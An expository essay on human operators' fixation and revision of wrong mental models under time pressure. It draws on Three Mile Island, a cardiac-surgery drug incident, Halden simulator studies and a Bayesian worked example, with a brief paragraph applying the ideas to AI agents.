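# Detecting and revising wrong mental models under time pressure: human operators and AI agents

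## How a wrong picture of a system forms and what it takes to change it

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and with one another in technical systems, have long studied operators who misjudge what a system is doing and have little time to correct the mistake. Such operators fly airliners, run reactors, command warships and give anaesthetics. They see little of the process they control, so they infer what it is doing and what it will do next from instruments, alarms and colleagues.

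The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led engineers, psychologists and regulators to discuss "human error" together. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) reviewed fifteen years of that discussion. It treats a wrong action or assessment as the starting point of an investigation, because the factors that produce it also produce good performance on other days. Wrong actions and assessments have recently appeared in AI agents too, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks on computers.

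### The basic terms, in one cold room

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, used to explain what the system has done and predict what it will do. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007) use the term in much this way in *FOCUS*, a study of how US Army officers make sense of confusing reports. Nobody's model of a complicated machine is complete. Cook and Woods (1994), in *Operating at the Sharp End*, call an inaccurate or incomplete model "buggy".

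A situation assessment is the current judgement of what state the system is in. People use a mental model to form it, but either the assessment or the model can be wrong while the other is sound.

Someone comes home in January to a room at 15 degrees and presses "boost" on a wall unit that can heat or cool, which runs it at full power for half an hour. This person's mental model, that the unit blows warm air whenever the room is cold, is wrong because the unit has heating and cooling modes that must be selected by hand. A mode is an operating state that determines how a machine responds to a given input. The unit is still in cooling mode from the summer, so the assessment "it is heating the room" is also false. Pressing "boost" is a mode error, an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the system is in another. A flatmate with a correct mental model could make the same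 error because of a wrong assessment alone, if she knew about the two modes but forgot that nobody had switched the unit back in autumn.

If the room gets colder and the person wrongly concludes that a window must be open, they have made a diagnosis error, a wrong judgement of the system's state. If they understand what has happened but hit "timer" instead of the "mode" button beside it, they have made an execution error, a slip or omission in carrying out a correctly chosen action. Mode errors are harder to classify. The design researcher Donald Norman classed them as slips, but Woods and colleagues object that the operator has also lost track of the device's state. The distinction between diagnosis and execution errors matters in practice because a larger, better-spaced button helps someone whose finger slips but not someone who presses the intended button because of a false belief.

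Ten minutes later, the air from the vent is cold, the thermometer reads 14 degrees and the display shows a snowflake. The person decides that the unit needs time to warm up, that the thermometer is slow, and that the snowflake must be a frost warning. This is fixation, which means keeping an assessment of a situation despite evidence against it that the person could have used. In *Perspectives on Human Error*, Woods and Cook apply the term only when the behaviour persists over time and the person had real opportunities to revise. Someone who had no thermometer or display and couldn't feel the air from the vent would lack information about the unit's state, which is a different problem with different remedies.

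### How the picture forms

Most wrong assessments are reasonable when people first make them. Evidence about an incident usually arrives over minutes or hours, so people have to make a provisional judgement before they have all of it. Woods and Cook observe that in cases of fixation, this early judgement usually fits the evidence available at the time. It becomes wrong later, when the incident departs from the expected course and people don't revise their judgement.

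In what researchers call garden-path problems, the early cues point strongly to a plausible wrong answer, and the cues for the right answer come later and are usually weaker. A diagnostic method that normally works well then misleads even a competent person. In other cases, the operator has the knowledge needed to correct the picture but doesn't recall it, because nothing in the situation resembles the setting in which they learned it. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. It is one reason why people recognise the answer at once when told it afterwards, and why a written exam is a poor guide to what an operator will think of on the job.

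The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman proposed a general account of this process in 2006. Klein's web page *Data-Frame Theory* summarizes it as fitting data into a frame while fitting a frame around the data. Jennifer Phillips, of Klein's research firm, describes a frame as a story, script or map that people use to select and interpret information. In the terms used for the cold room, a frame is a situation assessment together with the parts of the mental model that support it.

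The important claim is that data and frames influence each other. One or two early pieces of data act as anchors and bring a frame to mind. The frame then determines what the person looks at next, what they treat as noise and how they interpret ambiguous readings. Sieck and colleagues estimate that people use at most three or four anchors. If that is right, a single misleading item at the start can shape how a person interprets everything that follows. They also found no sign that experts carry a full working model of a complex system in their heads. Experts have more fragments than novices, such as local links of cause and effect and rules of thumb, and they assemble these into a model when they need one.

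Sieck and colleagues distinguish six things people do with a frame:

- They elaborate it, adding new data and inferences.
- They question it, when data do not fit or an expectation fails.
- They preserve it, by finding reasons why the awkward data do not count.
- They compare it with rival frames and look for evidence that would separate them.
- They seek a frame, when they have none that works.
- They reframe, which can include going back to data they had thrown out and reading them afresh.

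Drivers who get lost show how preserving a frame can go wrong. The researchers collected fourteen such incidents and noticed that drivers would "bend the map" by treating a landmark that did not match their supposed location as a slightly different one that did. Each forced match then supported the next.

The evidence for this account is modest. The lost drivers were researchers at Klein's own firm who had volunteered their stories, and the rest comes largely from interviews and exercises with small groups. The account describes well what people do, but it does not predict who will abandon a wrong frame or when, and Sieck and colleagues write that the six activities need to be specified more precisely. *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking* (Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023) adds, from 23 cases, that people build an explanation as a chain of events and judge whether each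 link is plausible. Every link can seem plausible even when the whole chain is very unlikely.

### The steps of revision

Changing a wrong assessment takes a sequence of steps, and if any step fails, the assessment stays in place. Woods and colleagues reconstruct in detail an incident during heart surgery that illustrates this sequence.

The team was giving a patient sodium nitroprusside, a potent drug that lowers blood pressure, through an electronic controller that detected flow by counting falling drops. A valve in the tubing was shut, so no drops fell and the controller sounded an alarm. One of the physicians opened the valve. Someone had assembled the controller in a way that allowed free flow, so the drug now ran into the patient in a continuous stream. Because a stream has no separate drops, the controller gave the same no-flow alarm. The blood pressure was already falling, so the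 physician pressed "off", which cut the power but did not stop the stream. The systolic pressure fell from above 160 to below 60.

**Someone has to notice the discrepancy.** The physicians noticed the falling pressure at once but not the falling level of the drug, because the controller's sensor hid the drip chamber and an aluminium shield covered the bag. A display can also obscure an event even when it shows every number. On the Apollo 13 mission in 1970, the pressure in an oxygen tank rose from 996 to 1,008 pounds per square inch and then collapsed to 19, all within about four seconds. The flight controller's screen showed these figures among 54 changing values, two of which had behaved abnormally. No one saw the change as it happened, and the team needed 54 minutes to work out that an explosion in the oxygen system had caused their many other alarms.

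**The discrepancy has to seem worth pursuing.** People who hear false alarms every day learn to ignore alarms, and they are usually right to. In an exercise with twelve US Army specialists, Sieck and colleagues found that the less experienced specialists were more likely to treat important messages as noise. The experienced ones were more willing to ask whether a message was reliable.

**The operator has to recognize that the misfit comes from a wrong assessment, not a faulty instrument.** This is the hardest step in many incidents, because the gauge may really be broken, and blaming it lets the operator keep the existing picture intact. In the operating theatre, the instrument instead misled the physicians by seeming to confirm their picture. The no-flow alarm and the dark display both fit their belief that no drug was running. They looked elsewhere for the cause because they assumed that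 a controller that was "off" could not be responsible, and that was the assumption they needed to question.

**People who doubt one explanation still have to think of another.** The psychologist Kevin Dunbar, whose work Sieck and colleagues summarise, gave people in a simulated genetics laboratory a wrong starting hypothesis. Those who kept looking for support for it never found the true mechanism, while those who switched to trying to explain the results that did not fit tended to find it. Sieck and colleagues looked for the same habit among people with different amounts of military experience, using a real case from Kosovo. US forces had reduced the armed escort on a bus for Serb students, and the number of riders fell from 60–80 a day to ten. Half of the experts asked why the students had stopped riding, compared with 4% of trained novices and 10% of laypeople. Asking did not guarantee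 finding the answer, though, and only three participants in the whole experiment realised that the students' mothers were keeping them at home. More experienced participants also tended to be more confident but not more accurate, so the researchers call their evidence on whether experts fixate less "quite mixed".

**Someone has to test the alternative explanation with an observation that could distinguish it from the current one.** The team could tell whether the drug was flowing by looking at the nitroprusside bag, but not by looking again at the controller's display, which would be dark either way. They looked at the bag more or less by accident, when they decided to infuse a drug to raise the pressure and someone went to hang its bag on the same stand. By then the nitroprusside was nearly gone.

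**Finally, the action has to change.** An operator may accept a new diagnosis but carry on with a plan based on the old one, especially when the plan is half complete and other people are following it. The action can also be right before the diagnosis is. The heart team did not know that the patient had received an overdose of nitroprusside, but the drugs they gave were close to ideal for counteracting it, and the patient suffered no lasting harm. When the immediate danger can be treated while the cause is still in doubt, a wrong diagnosis does much less harm. This is not always possible, because some treatments that are right for one cause are disastrous for another.

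### Three patterns of fixation

De Keyser and Woods, in work from 1990 that Woods and colleagues summarise, described three ways in which fixation shows itself in behaviour.

In the pattern called "this and nothing else", people hold on to a single explanation or plan. They keep repeating the same action or checking the same reading, often even though they can see that it is not working. This repetition makes the pattern fairly easy for an onlooker to spot.

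In "everything but that" fixation, operators jump between many ideas, but those ideas never include the correct explanation. From outside, the operators don't seem fixated. The heart team's search for causes of low blood pressure partly fit this pattern, because the cause was the one device they had ruled out.

In "everything is O.K.", people do not accept that there is a problem. There may be several signs of trouble, but they interpret each one as harmless. Revision stops almost at the start because no discrepancy seems worth pursuing.

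These patterns call for different help. Someone stuck on one idea needs a rival idea, and someone with too many ideas needs to review what they have ruled out. Neither remedy helps much when a team sees no problem. In each pattern, people have trouble seeing their own fixation, and Woods and colleagues report that breaking it usually takes someone who looks at the evidence without having formed the earlier assessment.

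All three labels are easy to apply unfairly after an accident. Woods and colleagues admit that there is no agreed standard for when a cue "should" have alerted an operator. Woods and Cook review experiments on hindsight in which people who knew how an event turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely all along, even when the experimenter had warned them against doing so. In one study, anaesthetists judged the same care substandard when the outcome was bad and acceptable when it was neutral. Anyone explaining an accident therefore needs to establish what the operators could see at each moment, and what else it could have meant, before calling them fixated.

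### What explaining away costs: a worked example

In a made-up example, an operator believes a valve is shut, and past experience suggests only a 5% chance that it is open. Three cues then arrive in turn: a warm pipe, a rising tank level and an odd sound. Each is four times as likely if the valve is open as if it is shut, and they are independent, meaning that only the valve links them.

A 5% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The rule for combining independent evidence, Bayes' rule, is to multiply the odds by four for each cue:

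1/19 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/19

Odds of 64 to 19 are a probability of 64/83, or about 77%. The valve is now probably open.

An operator who instead explains each cue away as it arrives still has an estimate of 5% after all three. The operator decides that the pipe is warm because the room is warm, that the tank gauge drifts, and that the pump has always been noisy. Each explanation is reasonable, but the operator uses it to discount the cue completely. A subtler mistake is to give each cue its proper weight and then forget it, so that the estimate is back at 5% when the next cue arrives. This operator reaches 17% three times, concludes each time that the valve is probably shut, and never combines the cues.

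| How the operator treats the cues | Before any cue | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs them together | 5% | 17% | 46% | 77% |
| Explains each away | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Weighs each alone, then forgets it | 5% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Weighs them together, but instruments fail half the time | 5% | 9% | 15% | 25% |

People also err by revising a first judgement less than new evidence warrants, which *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* describes as anchoring bias. An operator who ended at 20% in this example would have taken some account of the evidence but would still be acting on the wrong belief.

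The last row of the table shows a case in which the operator is right to keep believing that the valve is shut. Suppose, as before, that each cue appears 80% of the time when the valve is open and 20% of the time when it is shut, a ratio of four to one. Suppose also that the instruments fail half the time, and that a failed instrument shows the cue half the time whatever the valve's position. The cue then appears 65% of the time with the valve open and 35% with it shut, a ratio of less than two to one. Three such cues raise the estimated probability that the valve is open to only 25%. The operator's belief is also reasonable if the cues keep their original four-to-one ratio but all three readings come from one sensor, because they then amount to a single cue and the probability is 17%.

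Discounting evidence is thus part of competent work. Woods and colleagues describe a conflict between following up every odd signal, which keeps an operator from ever forming a coherent picture, and following up none, which means missing the signal that matters. They noted in 1994 that hardly anyone had studied how practitioners manage this conflict. Operators can be asked to discount a cue in proportion to how often such cues mislead, and to keep count of how many they have discounted.

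### What time pressure takes away

Under time pressure, people drop checks first. Evidence takes effort to find and interpret, some of it appears only after a deliberate test, and the process keeps changing in the meantime. Woods and Cook point out that time pressure forces people to act on what they have, and that doing nothing is then also a decision. Woods and colleagues suggest that the team in the heart operation might have reconsidered what "off" meant if the falling pressure had not taken all their attention. Looking at the bag would have taken seconds, but nobody had a reason to look there.

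People under time pressure also consider fewer alternative explanations. Thinking of a less familiar explanation can depend on seeing the whole pattern of evidence, which people may never do if they are dealing with one item after another. They fall back on simpler methods, which is often sensible. Woods and Cook cite experiments in which simplified ways of choosing produced more correct choices under time pressure than thorough ones. But people using a shortcut get no warning when it does not suit the case. A sudden event may also cause startle, a bodily reflex, in addition to surprise, the recognition that events do not fit one's expectations.

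Teams find it harder to consult a colleague in the situations where consultation would help most. Woods and Cook describe how the further a situation departs from the textbook, the more the team has to monitor, discuss and decide, and the more it needs specialist knowledge that the people present may lack. Explaining the situation to a newcomer takes time that the team wants for other things. So the colleague who could look at the evidence afresh either does not come or receives a hurried summary that presents the wrong assessment as fact.

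In the valve example, a careful operator who must decide after one cue puts the chance that the valve is open at 17%, and is correct at that point to think it is probably shut. Better reasoning would not help, because the other two cues have not arrived. But the severity of a mistake matters as well as its likelihood, so a precaution might help, such as closing a second valve further down the line. This would do little harm if the first valve is shut and would give protection if it is open.

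### AI agents, context and stated reasoning

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reading their results. Its context is the text it has at a given step, including its own earlier reasoning and actions. An agent's actions depend on its "mental model", which is its working idea of a system, and its "situation assessment", which is its judgement of the system's current state. Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This stated reasoning, or chain of thought, is often the best available record of how an agent assessed its situation, but it may not reflect everything that drives the action. An early mistake can stay in the context as part of the input to every later step. A separate copy of the same model that starts without that text can serve as fresh eyes.

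## Three Mile Island and the simulator studies that followed

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized-water reactor, in which pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid at around 600 degrees Fahrenheit. The water then runs through thin tubes in the steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. On 28 March 1979, a valve in the reactor's own circuit stuck open and let water escape for more than two hours. The crew limited the flow from pumps that could have replaced the lost water because they believed the reactor had too much.

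Two official inquiries reconstructed that morning. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny reported in October 1979. The lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led the other inquiry, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and reported in January 1980.

### From the stuck valve to the block valve

Just after 4:00 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The steam generators could no longer remove enough heat from the reactor, so the pressure in its cooling circuit rose, and about three seconds later a relief valve opened at 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi), as designed. A few seconds after that, the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction. The core still needed water to carry away the heat from radioactive decay, which continues for days after a shutdown.

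The pressure fell, and the relief valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident. It stuck open, but its control-panel lamp went dark, so the crew concluded that the valve had shut. The lamp was lit only while the mechanism that opened the valve had electric power, so it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The drug controller's dark display misled the physicians in the heart operation in much the same way.

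Two minutes in, the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the circuit. This high-pressure injection would probably have kept the core covered if the crew had left it alone.

They cut it back because of the water level in the pressurizer, a tall tank connected to the circuit that holds water with a cushion of steam above it. No instrument measured the water in the core, so operators judged how much the whole circuit held by the pressurizer level. This normally works because the rest of the circuit is full of liquid, so any gain or loss of water changes the level in the pressurizer. But this time the level rose while the circuit was emptying, because the open relief valve was on top of the pressurizer. Water flowed up towards the leak, and as the pressure dropped, hot water elsewhere in the circuit turned to steam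 and pushed more liquid into the tank.

The operators had also learned to fear a full pressurizer. A full pressurizer has no steam cushion, which makes the circuit "solid", and a small change in temperature can cause a damaging swing in pressure. About two and a half minutes after injection began, the operator Edward Frederick shut off one pump and reduced the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute. He told the Kemeny commission that the fast-rising pressurizer level had convinced him the injection was excessive.

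In the report's terms, the crew made a diagnosis error, caused by a fault in their mental model. Frederick turned the controls he meant to turn. He was following the rule that a high level means plenty of water, which had always been true in normal operation.

Another crew had made the same mistake in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Its reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. Those operators also saw the pressurizer level rise and cut the injection. They found the open valve after about twenty minutes, and little harm followed because the reactor was running at low power. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to warn other plants, but it had not done so before the Three Mile Island accident. Two crews at different plants made the same mistake, which suggests that the cause was more what the industry taught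 about the pressurizer than the operators' attention or temperament.

### The evidence that arrived in the next two hours

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the panel could not separate the important ones from the rest. The printer that logged them eventually fell more than two hours behind. Eight minutes in, an operator discovered that valves on the backup supply to the steam generators had been left shut, and opened them. This was a real fault with an obvious fix, but it took the crew's attention at a critical time and gave them a ready explanation for the plant's odd behavior.

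Water from the relief valve ran into a drain tank. At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. At about 4:15 the drain tank's safety disc burst. The tank's gauges were on the back of the control panel, where an operator at the main controls could not see them.

The pipe leading away from the relief valve was hot. One of the plant's emergency procedures gave a temperature of 200 degrees as a sign that the valve was open. But this valve, or one beside it, had been leaking for some time, and the pipe was often close to 200 degrees. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, remembered readings of around 230, while the plant's records show 285. He attributed the temperature to the known leak and to heat left over from the valve's brief opening at the start of the accident.

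This was a reasonable way to treat one reading. Steam cools as it expands through a valve, so even a fully open valve would leave the pipe far cooler than the reactor. Someone who expected 600 degrees from an open valve could see 285 and feel reassured. The readings over time were better evidence, because the pipe would have cooled if the valve had closed, and it had stayed hot for over an hour.

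Soon after 5:00, the pumps that circulated water through the core began to shake badly because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The operators shut down two of them at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41 to prevent damage. Meanwhile, an instrument outside the reactor counted more neutrons than it should have, because steam bubbles block fewer neutrons than liquid water does. The crew noticed this discrepancy and took it seriously, but they pursued the wrong explanation, fearing that the chain reaction was starting up again.

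Once the last pumps were off, little water moved through the core, and its upper part was soon exposed to steam. By then the cooling circuit had lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its water.

At 6:22 someone closed the block valve, a second valve on the same pipe, and the leak stopped. Accounts differ on how this came about. Dave Strobhar, an engineer who once worked at the plant, says in Chemical Processing's *Fixing Fixation Problems in the Chemical Industry* (2024) that the incoming shift supervisor ordered it closed over the crew's objections. Rogovin's inquiry also credited the newcomer, Brian Mehler, with a large part in it. The Kemeny commission was less sure. Frederick had testified that a supervisor from the next shift suggested closing the valve, but also that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. Leland Rogers, a Babcock & Wilcox representative,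 recalled asking about the block valve by telephone around the same time.

The episode is weaker evidence for the value of a newcomer than it is often made out to be. Someone who had not spent two hours with the old explanation probably did prompt the change, but closing the block valve was also an easy, low-risk test that the crew could have made at any point, without first being sure what was wrong. It had almost no downside if the relief valve was already shut, and a rise in pressure would have shown them if the relief valve was open.

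Closing the valve did not lead the operators to revise the rest of their assessment. The circuit was by then badly short of water, but they waited most of another hour before restoring substantial injection. When engineers looked inside the reactor in the 1980s, they found that about half of the core had melted.

### The missed inference

Two ordinary readings were enough to show that the reactor was losing its coolant as liquid. Water boils at a higher temperature when it is under pressure, and standard steam tables give the boiling point for each pressure. In normal operation the circuit ran at about 2,155 psi, where water boils at about 645 degrees. The hottest coolant, leaving the core, was at about 605. The difference is the margin to boiling:

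645 − 605 = 40 degrees

About six minutes into the accident the pressure had fallen to roughly 1,350 psi, where water boils at about 580 degrees. The coolant was also at about 580:

580 − 580 = 0 degrees

The water in the circuit was boiling, and the steam held up the column of water in the pressurizer. The pressurizer level that the operators were watching therefore no longer measured how much water the core had.

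Neither the temperature nor the pressure looked alarming alone. The temperature was slightly lower than usual, as expected after a shutdown, and low pressure has many causes. Operators could see the danger only by comparing the temperature with the boiling point at that pressure, which the panel did not display. They had to look it up, and the crew had no reason to, since they believed the circuit was nearly full of water. The NRC later required plants to install a display of the margin to boiling.

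Later in the morning, temperature alone was enough to identify steam, without a comparison with pressure. According to a legal filing by the citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert (TMIA), the temperature in the pipes leaving the core was above 700°F. Water boils at about 655°F at 2,255 psi, the pressure at which the relief valve opens. Keeping it liquid at 700°F takes about 3,090 psi, and the reactor never came near that, so the pipes contained steam. The steam was also well above its boiling point. Steam in close contact with water does not stay that hot for long, so some of the fuel was heating steam with no liquid around it.

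The filing is part of a dispute over what the operators and managers understood on the day. At about 1:50 p.m. the pressure in the containment building jumped by 28 psi when hydrogen from the damaged core burned. Several people in the control room took the spike for an electrical fault. TMIA listed the open valve, the reduced injection and the extreme temperatures as reasons they should have believed the reading. TMIA was arguing a case, and its list combines what different people saw at different hours. But the items were real, and staff had explained away other evidence too. When technicians measured the temperature inside the core by hand that morning, some readings were above 2,000 degrees and others were near 200, and an engineer decided that all of them were unreliable.

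"Fixation" fits the crew's second hour better than the first ten minutes, when they had a plausible picture of the plant, a misleading lamp and many alarms at once. The word is too harsh for that early period. By the second hour, a pipe had stayed hot, pressure was low while the water level was high, there was water in the building and the pumps were shaking. The crew had found a separate explanation for nearly every one of these signs. As in the earlier valve calculation, it was reasonable to accept any one of the explanations, but not all of them together.

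### What crews in simulators caught and what they missed

One accident can't show whether such errors usually persist. David Woods studied this question using recordings of experienced nuclear crews handling simulated emergencies, and reported the results in 1984. The crews caught many of their own execution errors, such as a missed step or a wrong switch, but not their diagnosis errors, which were noticed only when someone new looked at the evidence. The psychologist James Reason made this result widely known in *Human Error* (1990).

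The difference makes sense because people check results against what they intended. An operator who means to start pump A but starts pump B has a correct intention to check against, so he soon notices the slip when pump A's flow stays at zero. An operator who has misjudged the state of the plant does exactly what he intended. He has to find the mistake from the plant's response, which he interprets using the same wrong picture. Frederick cut the injection because the level was too high, then watched to see whether it would fall. When it stayed high, this seemed to confirm that there was too much water.

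The finding does not explain why outsiders succeed. A newcomer lacks the earlier assessment, but also arrives when more evidence is available and does not have to operate the plant while thinking. Sometimes the newcomer is also more senior or knows more. At Three Mile Island, Mehler had all of these advantages except perhaps the last. To separate their effects, an experimenter would have to give late-arriving evidence to both the original crew and equally skilled newcomers, then compare how many in each group changed the diagnosis. The finding also comes from simulators, where the outsider is often an instructor or experimenter who knows the right answer.

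Strobhar argues for the same remedy in Chemical Processing. He calls shift change a powerful but accidental cure for fixation, and recommends that one crew member leave the valves and alarms to others and ask whether the overall picture makes sense. He also describes a "two-strike rule", under which operators reassess the situation after two readings that do not fit. His example is a training exercise in which he was sure a pump was failing. He blamed a normal tank level reading on a bad transmitter and then ignored pressure spikes in the reactor, although water in the feed would have explained everything.

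These are an experienced engineer's opinions, and he offers no data for them. The two-strike rule usefully makes people keep count, but it treats all strikes alike. Within seconds, operators at Three Mile Island would have had two readings that did not fit, and within minutes they would have had dozens, most of them unimportant. The rule might have helped more at 5:00, when the alarms were no longer new and the pipe was still hot.

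After the accident, the NRC required plants to have a shift technical advisor, an engineer who can assess an emergency without also operating the controls. The advisor can offer something like a fresh view, but one who has been with the crew since the start of the shift may share its understanding of the situation. An advisor who disagrees with the crew still has to persuade the supervisor. Both problems are relevant to the Halden simulator study described below.

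### Procedures that do not ask for a diagnosis

If crews are poor at finding their own wrong diagnoses, one answer is to make safety depend less on the diagnosis. In 1979 emergency procedures were mostly organised by event. The crew decided what had happened, such as a loss of coolant or a broken steam pipe, and then followed the instructions for that event, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong instructions. The crew at Three Mile Island did not work through the loss-of-coolant procedure because they did not think they were losing coolant.

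After the accident, the industry developed symptom-based procedures, which operators use to respond to instrument readings, whatever the cause of the trouble. The operators protect a short list of functions: keeping the chain reaction stopped, keeping the core cool, removing heat through the steam generators, and keeping the reactor circuit and the containment building intact. They check the readings for each function against set values. If any functions are under threat, they take the listed steps to restore them, starting with the most urgent function.

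An early example of such a rule came within days. In Bulletin 79-05A of April 1979, the NRC told operators of Babcock & Wilcox reactors when they were allowed to stop high-pressure injection. They had to keep it running until one of two conditions held:

- Both low-pressure injection pumps were delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute each, and the situation had been stable for 20 minutes.
- High-pressure injection had run for 20 minutes, and all the coolant temperatures were at least 50 degrees below the boiling point for the current pressure.

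The rule would have stopped Frederick at once on the morning of the accident. Injection had been running for two and a half minutes, not the required 20. The margin to boiling was also shrinking to nothing. With coolant at 580 degrees, a 50-degree margin requires a pressure of roughly 1,900 psi, at which water boils at 630 degrees. The recorded pressure was several hundred psi lower. A crew following the rule could go on believing that the relief valve was shut, and the core would still get its water.

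The second condition also required the crew to restart injection if the 50-degree margin did not last after they stopped it. A crew that stopped too early would thus correct the action in response to a reading, without first recognising that their judgement had been wrong. They would not have to do the hardest steps of revising their mental model under time pressure.

It also moves much of the thinking to the people who write the rules, and they can be wrong too. In the same bulletin, the NRC told plants to keep at least one of the large coolant pumps running in each loop while injection was on. By late July it had reversed this and told operators to stop all of these pumps if low pressure had started the injection. New calculations had shown that for certain small leaks, running the pumps and losing them later could uncover the core. Rule writers have weeks to check their work while a crew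 has minutes, but a mistake in a procedure reaches every crew that follows it.

More fundamentally, a list of symptoms covers only what its writers thought of. Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Paul Lewis studied this in a 1994 report for the NRC, NUREG/CR-6208, in which crews faced two demanding emergencies on the training simulators of two plants. In one, the plant lost the means to remove heat from the reactor. In the other, reactor water escaped through a connected low-pressure system into a building outside the containment, where it couldn't be collected and pumped back in the usual way. The crews used modern procedures but still had to work out for themselves what was happening and plan a response for the parts of the event that the procedures did not fully address. Crews that understood the situation could tell when a step in the procedures did not suit it.

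This qualifies the lesson of Three Mile Island without overturning it. A crew can keep the core cool for a time without knowing where the water is going, but someone must eventually find the leak, which requires a diagnosis.

### Five crews and the second leak

In *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018) studied how operators search for a diagnosis once such procedures are in use. They reanalysed recordings that other researchers had made in 2014 at the Halden laboratory in Norway. Five crews of licensed operators from three plants each worked through two emergencies on a simulator modelled on a Swedish pressurized-water reactor. A former operator and trainer scored each crew from 1 to 5 on the critical tasks.

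The first emergency began when a blast at a nearby construction site shook the control room and released radioactive material in all three steam generators. Twelve minutes in, a tube in steam generator 2 began to leak. At 20 minutes, a tube in generator 3 also began to leak, and the leak grew in stages until the tube ruptured completely at 40 minutes. Reactor water is radioactive, and a leaking tube lets it into the steam side, from which relief valves can release it to the air. The crew therefore had to isolate both damaged generators and cool the reactor without using those generators' relief valves.

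The large rupture in generator 3 hid the small leak in generator 2. Radiation from a big source also registers on nearby detectors, which operators call "shine", so a high reading at generator 2 could have come from generator 3. The pressure in generator 2 was also steady for long periods. A crew that believed there was only one leak had been right for the first eight minutes of leaking, and could explain everything that came later without a second leak.

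Only crew 5 found the second leak on its own. Its members asked for information about generator 2, made sure they received it, and acted to isolate the generator. They spoke of a "ruptured steam generator or generators", while the middle-scoring crews soon spoke of only one. Crew 5 scored 4.7 on average, the highest of the five.

Two of the five crews found both leaks, but one of them, Crew 3, had help from the experimenters. The crew had called a field operator, who takes measurements out in the plant, but had not opened the valves he needed to take a sample, and did not call him back once they were open. After some discussion, the experimenters playing the field operator called the control room and reported radiation in both generators. The crew then changed its assessment and promptly began to isolate generator 2, although it still used that generator for cooling.

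Of the crews that didn't find the leak, crews 1 and 2 came closest. They suspected generator 2, opened the valves and sent someone to take samples, but then dropped the idea without following up on the results. They had noticed the discrepancy, thought of the right alternative and arranged the observation that would settle the question. The step of revision they missed was checking the result.

In crew 4, the reactor operator and the shift technical advisor suggested several times that the crew test generator 2. The supervisor believed otherwise and did not act on the suggestion, and the crew soon turned its full attention to generator 3. Crew 4 shows that a crew can fail to act on a correct doubt even when members raise it repeatedly. Across the study, crews with an advisor did no better than crews without one, but five crews are far too few to judge the role.

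Some of the middle-scoring crews changed their diagnosis but kept assuming that only one generator was damaged. They first attributed the readings at generator 3 to shine from generator 2. When the rupture grew, they reversed this and attributed generator 2's readings to shine from generator 3, which an observer might have mistaken for flexibility.

Andersen and colleagues argue that the procedures made matters worse. All the crews first tried to get samples from the plant, and all but one gave up after entering the emergency procedures. To guard against wrong diagnoses, these procedures did not require anyone to know the cause. The researchers suspect that crews took this as a reason to stop looking for it.

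The second emergency tested this more directly. Reactor water leaked through the system that normally removes leftover heat and spilled onto the floor of another building, much as in one of the events Roth and her colleagues had used. A smaller leak elsewhere made the main one harder to find. The procedures did not ask crews to locate the leaks, though the researchers thought it best to try.

| Crew | Tried to locate the leaks | Score for finding the first leak | Score for finding the second leak | Score for cooling the reactor | Average |
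|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To a limited extent | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | Yes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 3 | No | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 4 | No | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | Yes | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

Crew 3 decided early that it had one minor leak. Crew 4 considered sending someone to look but decided there were too many possible places. Both are familiar reasons in real work for not sending someone to look, and in many emergencies they would be good ones. Crew 2 stayed in frequent contact with people in the plant, found both leaks and had the best average.

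The averages make searching look more helpful than they should, though, because two of the three scores measure whether a crew found the leaks, and crews that did not search were bound to do badly on those. On cooling the reactor, crew 3 did as well as crew 2 without looking for the leaks, while crew 5 searched hard and scored 1. Crew 5 had been repeating one procedure while starting another, and the researchers think the extra work may have hurt its cooling. Andersen and colleagues do report that the crews reached the goals in the procedures at about the same speed whether or not they searched. This is evidence against the worry that diagnosis wastes time, but crew 5's result is a reason to be cautious about it.

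There may be other explanations for this behaviour. The crews came from plants in another country, and the researchers think that some habits that failed in the study, such as not assigning people to a search, might have been right in their own plants. One researcher selected and coded the episodes, already knowing how each crew had scored. The study had no comparison group working with different procedures, so it cannot show that the procedures caused anyone to stop looking, and the paper describes its findings as exploratory.

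Andersen and colleagues propose redesigning the procedures, not abandoning them. They mention prompts that make people consider the opposite of what they believe. Such prompts have reduced confirmation bias in some earlier experiments, though attempts to counter bias through design have had mixed results overall. The Halden recordings also suggest a smaller change, which is to add a line to the procedure telling crews to ask for the sampling result. Crews 1 and 2 already had a sampler on the way to generator 2 and needed only that instruction.

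## The USS Vincennes and training officers to question their own assessment

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes had seven minutes to identify an aircraft flying towards them over the Persian Gulf, compared with the tens of minutes the Halden crews had to find a second leak. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

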